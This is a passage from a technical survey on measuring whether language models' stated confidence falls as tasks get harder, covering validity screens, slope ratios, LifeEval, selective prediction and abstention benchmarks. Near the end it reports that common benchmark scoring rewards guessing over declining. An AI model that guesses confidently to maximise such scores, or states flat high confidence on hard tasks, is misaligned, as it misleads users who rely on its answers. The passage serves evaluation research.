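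Saturation is common in large models too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it assigned to 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct. The ratings still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini.

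Small models can give nearly all their answers the highest confidence rating. A pre-registered test in 2026 gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of their ratings were at the ceiling. All seven models failed a validity screen, compared with a prediction that at least four would fail. Replacing the numerical ratings with ten categories reduced accuracy to below 5% in six models. Token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in stated confidence, though stated confidence varied very little.

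Changing the confidence scale helps a little. Dai and Wang got better results with a 0–20 scale than with 0–100 for every model. They divided how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones by how well the model does the task. With the 0–20 scale, this ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. When they restricted the scale to 60–100, ratings still clustered near the top.

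Where token probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues recover finer figures by weighting each digit by its probability:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes "95", but its probabilities for the tens digit were 70% for 9, 20% for 8 and 10% for 6, and for the units digit 80% for 5 and 20% for 0. Weighting each digit by its probability gives a confidence of 85 + 4 = 89. For Qwen3-32B, this weighting increased the number of distinct confidence values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE barely changed. The finer figures are useful for setting thresholds, but they add little information about which answers are right.

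### Screening the figures

Before computing slopes, an evaluator can check whether the figures vary with correctness at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, proposes a screen modelled on the validity scales of personality tests, which catch people who answer "true" to everything. It needs a cut point above which confidence counts as high. Take a model that gets 400 of 500 questions right, with the cut at 90:

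| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 392 | 97 |
| Low confidence | 8 | 3 |

The November 2026 version of the screen runs in this order:

1. Remove questions the model did not answer and figures the software filled in. In one of Cacioli's datasets, a parser had entered 50 for 980 of a model's 1,500 answers.
2. Find the share of the commoner response, high or low. Here it is 97.8%. At 95% or more this is only a warning, since an accurate model may be right to be confident almost always.
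3. Find the share of right answers with low confidence, here 2%. At 50% or more, the model is doubting nearly everything.
4. Find the share of wrong answers with high confidence, here 97%. At 95% or more, the model is confident in nearly everything.
5. Subtract the share of wrong answers with low confidence (3%) from the share of right answers with low confidence (2%). A positive result would mean that confidence points the wrong way. Here it is −1 point.
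6. Report the correlation between high confidence and being right, here 0.03.

In steps 3 to 5, the verdict is "invalid" only if a confidence interval also clears a set limit, and otherwise it is "indeterminate". In step 4 the lower end of the interval must exceed 90%. Here it is just above 91%, so the signal is invalid. To pass, a model must trigger none of these flags, and its interval in step 5 must lie entirely below zero.

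An earlier version gave no verdict if any cell of the table held fewer than five answers. This model would have received no verdict under that rule, because a model that is confident in everything leaves the bottom right cell almost empty. Cacioli replaced the rule with a minimum of ten answers for each share. Certifying blanket confidence still takes at least 35 errors, or 139 if the share in step 4 is exactly 95%. A model with 95% accuracy makes 35 errors in about 700 questions.

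Whether a model's confidence is judged valid depends heavily on the cutoff. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 24 of 33 models were invalid with the cutoff at 50, because they almost never reported confidence that low. With the cutoff at 90 or 95, 28 or 29 were valid. A model can also pass when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Cacioli recommends choosing one cutoff in advance, preferably the threshold that users will apply.

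The screen comes from a single independent researcher and has not been tested on new data. The November version corrects serious errors in the first. One was a report that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inverted, which came from counting refusals as confident mistakes. The pre-registered test of small models used the screen before this revision, so the test's seven verdicts might change, though the ceiling rate would not. The newer data include large models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, 15 were rated valid, four indeterminate and one invalid, but only six of those verdicts recurred reliably when the screen was run on random halves of the questions. The arithmetic is simple enough that the screen is still worth running, with its verdict treated as a reason to look closer.

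### When to use a second channel

An evaluator can still report flat confidence in a model that fails the screen. A model that says 95% on every hard task misleads its users whatever the cause, and its stated confidence is enough to show this. The evaluator needs a second channel before claiming that the model has misjudged its chances or that it knows better than it says, and also when the stated figures are saturated or the result changes with the wording of the prompt.

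With access to the model, token probabilities or a probe can provide a second measure of confidence to compare with the stated one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* recommends treating high stated confidence with low internal confidence as a reason to flag the answer, withhold it or draw more samples. Without access, the main option is to measure how well repeated samples agree.

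Adding a model's stated confidence to another confidence measure may help little. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) combined stated confidence with another measure that needs no access to the model's internals. For Claude models, adding stated confidence raised AUROC by 0.112 on the exam MMLU-Pro but by only 0.006 on the science test GPQA.

The evaluator should also check whether internal confidence falls as tasks get harder, because it can be saturated too. If it falls with accuracy while stated confidence stays level, the system has information about its chances of success that the stated figure leaves out. If both stay level, the model may have misjudged the tasks, or it may have doubts that neither measure can register. In the fog experiment, both stayed high, but the models chose "I cannot tell" when given that option.

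## Computing the comparison between confidence and accuracy

Once every answer has a difficulty tier and a confidence figure, the comparison itself is simple arithmetic. For each tier, the evaluator computes accuracy and mean confidence, then fits a straight line to each against difficulty. For tier values y_t at difficulties d_t, with averages ȳ and d̄, the slope of the line is:

slope = Σ (d_t − d̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ (d_t − d̄)²

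If the tiers have no natural difficulty score, numbering them 1, 2, 3 will do. The confidence slope divided by the accuracy slope is the number of points by which confidence falls for each point of accuracy lost. Here is an invented example:

| Tier | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| 2 | 70% | 88% | 18 points |
| 3 | 50% | 86% | 36 points |

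Accuracy falls by 20 points per tier and confidence by 3, so the ratio of the confidence drop to the accuracy drop is 0.15. At a ratio of 1, confidence falls as fast as accuracy. At 0 it stays level, and below 0 it rises while accuracy falls. Both cases count as flat confidence. A ratio of 0.15 is partial flattening, though for most users it would be about as bad as flat confidence.

The ratio does not measure the overall level of confidence. A system that is 20 points too confident in every tier has a ratio of 1, so the evaluator should also report overconfidence in each tier.

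Average confidence and accuracy have to cover the same answers, which takes some care when confidence figures are missing. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about a folder of relevant financial documents, three times each, and repeated the test with many irrelevant documents added to the folder. In the second test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no confidence figure for nine of its answers, all wrong. Its accuracy was 67.5% with those answers and 72.8% without them. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, treated refusals on four-option questions as random guesses with 25% confidence, because dropping them would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better. Excluding answers and assigning them a confidence figure are both defensible if the evaluator reports how many answers were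 affected in each tier.

The evaluator should also compute the slopes separately for each measure of confidence, since some vary with difficulty much more than others. On Bao and colleagues' two sets of mathematics problems, disagreement among a model's answers to seven rewordings of a problem had mean rank correlations with difficulty of 0.53 and 0.56. Uncertainty about the next token had mean correlations of only 0.24 and 0.26, though the models tested were partly different.

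### Error bars

Measured accuracy is usually noisier than mean confidence. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, so the standard error of accuracy p over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points. Confidence figures tend to lie closer together. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error of their mean over 100 tasks is 2 points. The standard deviation can be much smaller. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of guessing authors' ages, the standard deviation of stated confidence was 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7 for Claude Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

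An evaluator can often measure the fall in confidence more precisely than the fall in accuracy. With 100 tasks in each of two tiers, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, while the margin for the fall in confidence is about 6 points.

Formulas like these assume that every answer is independent, which repeated runs of one task are not. Resampling whole tasks (a bootstrap) avoids the assumption:

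1. In each tier, draw as many tasks as the tier contains, at random and with replacement. Keep all of a task's runs and confidence figures together.
2. Recompute the tier averages, the slopes and their ratio from the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Sánchez resampled the 41 questions in this way, with 20,000 draws. The method matters in the hardest tier, which had only seven questions with three runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 57% of those 21 runs right when it had only the relevant documents. The standard error of that figure is 11 points if all 21 runs are independent, but 19 points if the three runs of each question always agree.

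The ratio is especially unstable when the fall in accuracy is uncertain, because that fall is the denominator. Adding the irrelevant documents lowered Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 24.4. Its mean confidence fell by about 7 points, based on Sánchez's published figures, which gives a ratio of 0.57. Dividing that fall in confidence by the two ends of the accuracy interval gives ratios of 0.3 and 4.6, so the data don't show whether the model lowered its confidence too little or too much.

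When the interval for the accuracy slope includes zero, the ratio has no useful upper limit. The slope of overconfidence against difficulty is a better measure to report in that case, because it is the confidence slope minus the accuracy slope and involves no division.

### What overall calibration misses

As the earlier example of constant 70% confidence showed, a system can have flat confidence and an ECE of zero. With more tiers, the errors that ECE misses can be larger. For example, a system might always state 60% confidence on three equally sized tiers where its accuracy is 90%, 60% and 30%. All its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy is also 60%, so the ECE is zero. Yet the system is 30 points underconfident on the easiest tier and 30 points overconfident on the hardest. ECE groups answers by confidence alone, so opposite errors in different tiers cancel when the answers share a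 bin.

The Brier score does reflect the fault. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The system that always states 60% scores 0.24. If it stated 90%, 60% and 30% in the three tiers, it would score 0.18. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure, partly because ECE depends on the number of bins. But a single Brier score doesn't show which tier is miscalibrated, so it can't replace the comparison by tier.

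*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small test of bird taxonomy, shows a related problem. GPT-4o had the best ECE score of the six models tested because its confidence, which hardly changed across tiers, happened to match its accuracy. Since accuracy was also flat, the good score did not come from errors cancelling out between tiers.

### What flat confidence proves

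Flat confidence proves that the system is miscalibrated in at least one tier, and the size of the mismatch sets a minimum for the error. Overconfidence rises from the easier tier to the harder one by the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence, so in at least one of the two tiers, confidence must be wrong by half that amount or more. In the invented example at the start of this section, accuracy fell by 40 points and confidence by 6, so the error in one of the end tiers had to be at least 17 points. (It was 36 in the hardest.)

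A system whose confidence stays flat as accuracy falls is not necessarily overconfident. If it states 50% confidence throughout while its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, it is calibrated on the hardest tasks and 40 points underconfident on the easiest. An evaluator who reports only the slope would give the same warning about this system as about one that is calibrated on easy tasks and wildly overconfident on hard ones.

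Flat confidence also does not prove that the confidence figures are useless. Suppose a system gets 90% of answers right on an easy tier, with 72% confidence in each right answer and 52% in each wrong one. On a hard tier it gets 50% right, with 80% confidence in each right answer and 60% in each wrong one. Mean confidence is flat, at 70% in both tiers. But every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1.0 and a user could catch every error by checking all answers below 70%.

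### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues' LifeEval is the cleanest published test of how confidence responds to difficulty. A typical question describes an American by sex and an age already reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, depending on the question's difficulty tier. The test has 808 questions, and all 11 models gave usable answers to 751 of them.

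Michael and colleagues did not need to wait for anyone to die, because US life tables give the true probability that a guess is right. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is:

P(right) = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from g − r to g + r

Here S_i is the probability that someone of that sex who has reached the stated age will live to age i, and q_i is the probability that a person aged i dies at that age. Scoring each answer by the resulting probability, instead of marking it right or wrong, removes the sampling noise that usually makes accuracy uncertain.

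On the hardest tier (within one year), the models averaged 34.2% confidence while the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. On the easiest tier (within 20 years), they averaged 80.5% confidence while the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. From the easiest tier to the hardest, confidence fell by 46.3 points and the true probability fell by 82.4, a ratio of 0.56.

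The results for single models take the form of a slope of overconfidence against difficulty. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability of success that any guess could achieve. For a model whose guesses are close to the best possible:

accuracy ≈ 1 − difficulty, so the accuracy slope ≈ −1

overconfidence slope = confidence slope − accuracy slope ≈ confidence slope + 1

An overconfidence slope of 1 therefore means that confidence stays flat, and an overconfidence slope of 0 means that it falls exactly as fast as accuracy. The last column of the table approximates the ratio of the confidence slope to the accuracy slope as 1 minus the published overconfidence slope.

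| Model | Type | ECE | Overconfidence (points) | Overconfidence slope | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.267 | 27 | 0.996 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.142 | 11 | 0.941 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.185 | 19 | 0.874 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.124 | 10 | 0.782 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.085 | 5 | 0.604 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.063 | −4 | 0.327 | 0.67 |
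| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.098 | 10 | 0.192 | 0.81 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.029 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.040 | −1 | 0.180 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.025 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.031 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.95 |

Most of the guesses were close enough to the best possible for the approximation to hold. The best guesses would have averaged 56.8% accuracy, and ten of the models averaged between 53.0% and 54.5%. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.4%. If its accuracy was 85% of the maximum at every difficulty, then its accuracy slope was −0.85 and its confidence rose slightly as the questions got harder.

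Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged about 80%, however narrow the margin. DeepSeek-R1's confidence fell almost as fast as its accuracy. The mean overconfidence slope was 0.732 for the six chat models and 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception, because it counts as a chat model here but behaves like the reasoning models.

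The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash illustrate the weakness of ECE in practice. GPT-4o's confidence fell by only 0.40 points for each point of accuracy lost, compared with 0.81 for Gemini. But GPT-4o has the better ECE and half the average overconfidence, so an evaluator who looked only at those columns would prefer it.

### How noisy confidence flattens a slope

Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise. On this view, we should expect partial flattening from any system that judges its chances imperfectly.

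The noise has to enter in a particular way, though. If a system forms a good estimate and then adds random error to its report, the errors average out within each tier and the slope stays the same, except near the ends of the confidence scale. The slope flattens when the system has only a noisy signal of its chances and sensibly discounts it, like the student in Moore and Healy's quiz example. The amount of noise determines how much weight the signal should get:

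confidence = m + λ(signal − m), with λ = V / (V + N)

Here m is the system's average success rate, V is the variance of its true chances of success across tasks, and N is the variance of the noise. In a tier where the true chance of success is p, the noise averages out and mean confidence is m + λ(p − m). So confidence falls by λ points for each point that accuracy falls. With m = 60% and λ = 0.5, three tiers with accuracy of 90%, 60% and 30% have mean confidence of 75%, 60% and 45%.

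A system that does this is still calibrated over all tasks together, and it can't do better with the information it has. If it has no information about difficulty, λ is 0 and its best policy is to state its average success rate every time, as in the zero-ECE example. Flat confidence can therefore be honest when a system lacks information about difficulty, but it still misleads a user who relies on it for a hard task.

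For noise to explain LifeEval's results, a ratio of 0.56 would require noise with a standard deviation about 0.9 times the spread of the true chances, which is not implausible for many tasks. A ratio of 0.05 would require noise more than four times as large as that spread. But LifeEval's questions state the margin, so a model hardly needs to guess that a one-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year one. Noise is therefore a weak explanation for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence barely changed with the stated margin. The reasoning models' results show that a much better response was possible.

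### Other objections to LifeEval

LifeEval is an unusual task, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that its results may not carry over to others. Models can probably match their confidence to difficulty more easily on LifeEval than on most tests, because they can tell from the question how hard it is. In a logic puzzle, by contrast, a model has to notice that its own reasoning has gone wrong.

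In the same paper, seven of the 11 models scored at least 50 points lower on law-school logic questions than on school reading comprehension. None of the seven lowered its mean confidence by more than about 11 points, and three raised it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% to 36% while its confidence rose from 79% to 86%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did well on LifeEval, fell from 98% accuracy to 42%, but its confidence fell only from 84% to 81%, a ratio of 0.06. This comparison is rougher than LifeEval because the two tests differ in topic and number of options, and only 86 logic questions were left after data cleaning. Still, it suggests that a good slope on LifeEval does not guarantee one on other tests. The other four models got over 95% of the logic questions right, so little drop in their confidence would be expected.

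Some models may also have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this in the models' reasoning. It found strong evidence in 22% of all answers, but the rate was about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-o3. Michael and colleagues argue that memorised tables should raise both accuracy and confidence, so the analysis of overconfidence still holds. But a model that remembers the tables can also work out the correct confidence from them, so memorisation could make its slope look better.

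When they kept only answers with no sign of the tables, the averages barely changed, to 0.728 for chat models and 0.197 for reasoning models. GPT-o3's slope worsened from 0.189 to 0.412, but on just 36 answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had good slopes, on 45 and 35 answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is stronger evidence that a model can do well without the tables, because it had a slope of 0.177 on 692 such answers.

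### Results from newer models

The models in LifeEval are from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the test on newer ones, so evidence about those has to come from tests with other aims. Don Moore, one of LifeEval's creators, has compared people with language models on a different task, guessing other people's survey answers. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* invited forecasts of the results until November 30, 2026.

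Sánchez's document questions come closest, because each has a difficulty level, defined as the number of linked look-ups it was designed to require. The table shows accuracy when the folder held only relevant documents.

| Look-ups | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 92.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 17 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 7 | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Sánchez does not give mean confidence for each level, but the overall means limit how far it can have fallen. Gemini's confidence averaged 99.9% over all 122 scored answers. Even if every shortfall from 100% came from the hardest level, its mean there would still be above 99%. Its confidence was therefore practically flat, falling by less than one point while accuracy fell by 43. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98.5%, so it fell by at most about 9 points while accuracy fell by 33. The ratio of its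 fall in confidence to its fall in accuracy was therefore at most 0.27.

Accuracy on the hardest level is the least reliable part of the comparison because that level has only seven questions. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording. A more lenient version of the grader changed 46 results from wrong to right across all the models and conditions, so accuracy may fall less than the original grading showed.

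Gemini could give low confidence figures. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, six of its answers had an average confidence of 23%, and all six were wrong. Among answers with a confidence figure, its mean confidence was about 6 points lower than with the clean folder and its accuracy about 12 points lower, so the ratio of the confidence drop to the accuracy drop was roughly 0.5. Perhaps models can detect a failed search more easily than a faulty inference from the right documents. That would also fit the contrast between LifeEval and the logic questions.

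ConfidenceBench tested 15 models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026, on 200 questions. Fifty of these were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On those, the models' confidence typically dropped to 25%, the chance of a random guess being right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also recent, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Its Brier score of 0.367 was about twice as bad as guessing at random and stating 25% every time. So newer models are not uniformly better, and smaller ones may be much worse.

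Other recent results show overconfidence on hard material without measuring a slope. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models were overconfident by 10 to 60 points on MMMU-Pro, a difficult exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that even models trained to state accurate confidence were underconfident on an easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on two harder ones.

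The largest gap for a leading model comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's mean confidence was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its confidence was still of some use for ranking problems by how likely it was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

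This can't show whether confidence stays flat as tasks get harder, though it looks like dramatic overconfidence on very hard ones. All the problems belong to one hard tier, and the model could not include any that it rated below 50%. Letting the model select the problems also inflates the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If a model's estimates contain random error, the problems it rates highest will include many that it has overrated, even if its estimates are right on average. A proper test would have someone else choose problems from several difficulty levels and would record the model's confidence on all of them, including those it rates as likely failures.

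## Letting the system decline hard cases

When ChatGPT picked out geometry problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, it was in effect declining the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction: the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines, for example by replying "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. An agent can also turn down a whole job. Two measures describe the result:

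coverage = tasks answered / all tasks

selective risk = wrong answers / tasks answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. If the system's more confident answers are wrong less often, it also lowers selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold.

Suppose a system gets 90% of easy tasks right and 40% of hard ones, and is given 50 of each. If it answers everything, it gets 45 + 20 = 65 right. If its confidence is lower on the hard tasks, it can decline those 50 and get 90% of the rest right. If its confidence is flat and carries no other information, it can only decline at random, so declining half the tasks leaves accuracy at 65%. The table gives the selective risk at several points on the curve for both systems and for a third whose confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

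| Coverage | Confidence falls with difficulty | Flat, uninformative confidence | Perfect knowledge of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 75% | 27% | 35% | 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| 25% | 10% | 35% | 0% |

The first system's curve stops improving at 50% coverage because its confidence separates easy tasks from hard ones, but not the easy tasks it will get right from those it will get wrong.

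### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on what an error costs compared with declining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a right answer costs nothing and the chance of being right is p, answering is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of declining

which is the same as p > 1 − (cost of declining / cost of an error). If an error costs 5 and declining costs 1, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

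With those penalties, a system that reports 90% confidence on the easy tasks and 40% on the hard ones answers the easy half and declines the rest. Its penalty is 25 for five errors plus 50 for declining, or 75 in total. A system that reports 90% on every task answers them all and has a penalty of 175. One that reports 65% on every task, its true average accuracy, declines them all and has a penalty of 100. When confidence is the same on every task, a threshold can only accept or reject all of them.

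### The share declined as a check

An evaluator can look for the same fault without asking for a confidence figure, by counting how often the system declines in each difficulty tier:

1. Run every task with an instruction to always answer, and compute accuracy in each tier.
2. Run the tasks again with permission to decline, using the same wording in every tier.
3. Compute the share declined and the selective risk in each tier.

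If accuracy falls from tier to tier in the first run and the share declined does not rise in the second, the system is not using difficulty to decide what to decline. The first run is necessary because a system that declines well may be 90% accurate on the tasks it answers in every tier, even if its accuracy would fall were it to answer them all.

This check can disagree with the one based on mean confidence. The previous section described an invented system with mean confidence of 70% in both tiers but higher confidence in every right answer than in any wrong one. With a threshold of 70%, it would decline 10% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. A system whose confidence falls from 99% on easy tasks to 85% on hard ones would decline nothing at a threshold of 80%. The two checks disagreed in the fog experiment, where models chose "I cannot tell" more often as the fog thickened but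 their confidence stayed high.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as declining. Refusals on safety grounds are not evidence about confidence, and vague replies are harder to classify. In Moon's main test without a set format for declining, the grader counted 12.7% of replies as declining in their first sentence and another 7.7% as declining without saying so in that sentence. Moon recommends repeating important comparisons with a second way of counting.

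### Declining and difficulty in models up to GPT-4

The most detailed evidence on whether models decline harder tasks more often covers models that are now old. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT series from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The tasks were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the largest city within a given distance, science questions, and transformations of text such as reordering a list. Each task came in 15 phrasings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total.

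Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into 30 bins by how likely people thought the average person was to fail them, and classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for nearly every model, which is the first requirement for this kind of check. But avoidance generally did not rise with difficulty, apart from weak correlations for the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science, and for a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In some other cases avoidance rose at first and then levelled off. Wrong answers almost always increased faster than avoidant ones.

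Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions than the raw models and gave more wrong answers instead. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. Much of the raw models' avoidance was output that made no sense as an answer, so the drop does not necessarily show a loss of caution. In the later models, more of the remaining avoidance came from explaining that the model did not know, which Zhou and colleagues count as an improvement, though not a consistent one. Avoidance also did not rise with difficulty, which matters more for this check.

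The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples of the same failure from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. These examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the failure still occurred but not how often.

In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, Moros-Daval (2025), who co-wrote the study, later tried to produce the missing pattern by applying confidence thresholds from 0 to 100 to a LLaMA model doing increasingly difficult arithmetic. The aim is a "safe operating area", a range of questions on which users get either a right answer or "I don't know". The two-page summary presents the results only as charts, but Moros-Daval usefully criticizes earlier work for judging thresholds by overall accuracy and ignoring which questions the model declined.

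### Questions with no answer

A question that no one can answer from the information given is an extreme case of difficulty. Accuracy is zero, so a system should always decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model declined, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem.

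Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. Recall was lower even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy further but left recall unchanged on one set of mathematics problems and lowered it on another.

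Doubt often appeared in the models' written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still not decline it.

Two reasoning models are not enough to show that reasoning training always has this effect, and newer evidence is mixed. In Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test, the reasoning version of Qwen3 Next 80B kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers (96%), while the ordinary version kept 73% of its errors. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had the opposite problem: it withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which also makes its decisions useless as a filter.

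Declining an unanswerable question also takes a different ability from declining a hard one. A model has to detect that a detail is missing from the question, rather than that its own arithmetic may be wrong, as with a hard sum. It could do well at one and badly at the other, so low recall on AbstentionBench is not evidence that a model's confidence stays flat on hard questions that do have answers.

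### How often current models decline

Models differ widely in how often they decline the same questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of questions. The Gemini models declined about 6%, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%.

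The test then replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so no answer could be right. Every model declined more often, but only by 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of the eight. The models that declined often evidently did so for reasons mostly unrelated to whether a correct option was there. This may be partly because they could not tell it was missing.

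Models very rarely refuse open-ended medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) found refusal rates of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash across nine languages. It counted only replies that refused and gave no information, so these figures exclude hedged answers.

The best evidence on what declining achieves in recent models comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked four models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, first without mentioning how they would score the answers. They then added a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they are inconsistent. They scored the same replies once by accuracy and once with a point deducted for each error. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. Together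 with accuracy, it gives approximate values for coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk | Coverage with check | Selective risk with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

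The check reduced selective risk for every model, so agreement between answers provided information about errors that the models had not used when deciding what to decline. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more often than the other models, but its selective risk was still 45%. Declining often therefore does not guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable.

None of these rates is broken down by difficulty, so they can't show whether current models decline more as tasks get harder. Someone running the check on a new model will have to measure that directly.

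If a model declines more often on harder tasks, that also does not prove that its confidence is the cause, since it could have learned to decline certain kinds of question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) addressed this by including both difficulty and confidence in its statistical model of declining. It measured a question's difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs, separately from the confidence recorded when the tested model answered. An evaluator can do the same to see whether confidence predicts declining among equally difficult questions.

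### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model may never decline because guessing scores better on most tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose and tune models partly by such scores, so they may end up with models that guess.

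The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If an error costs L points and declining scores zero, answering pays when:

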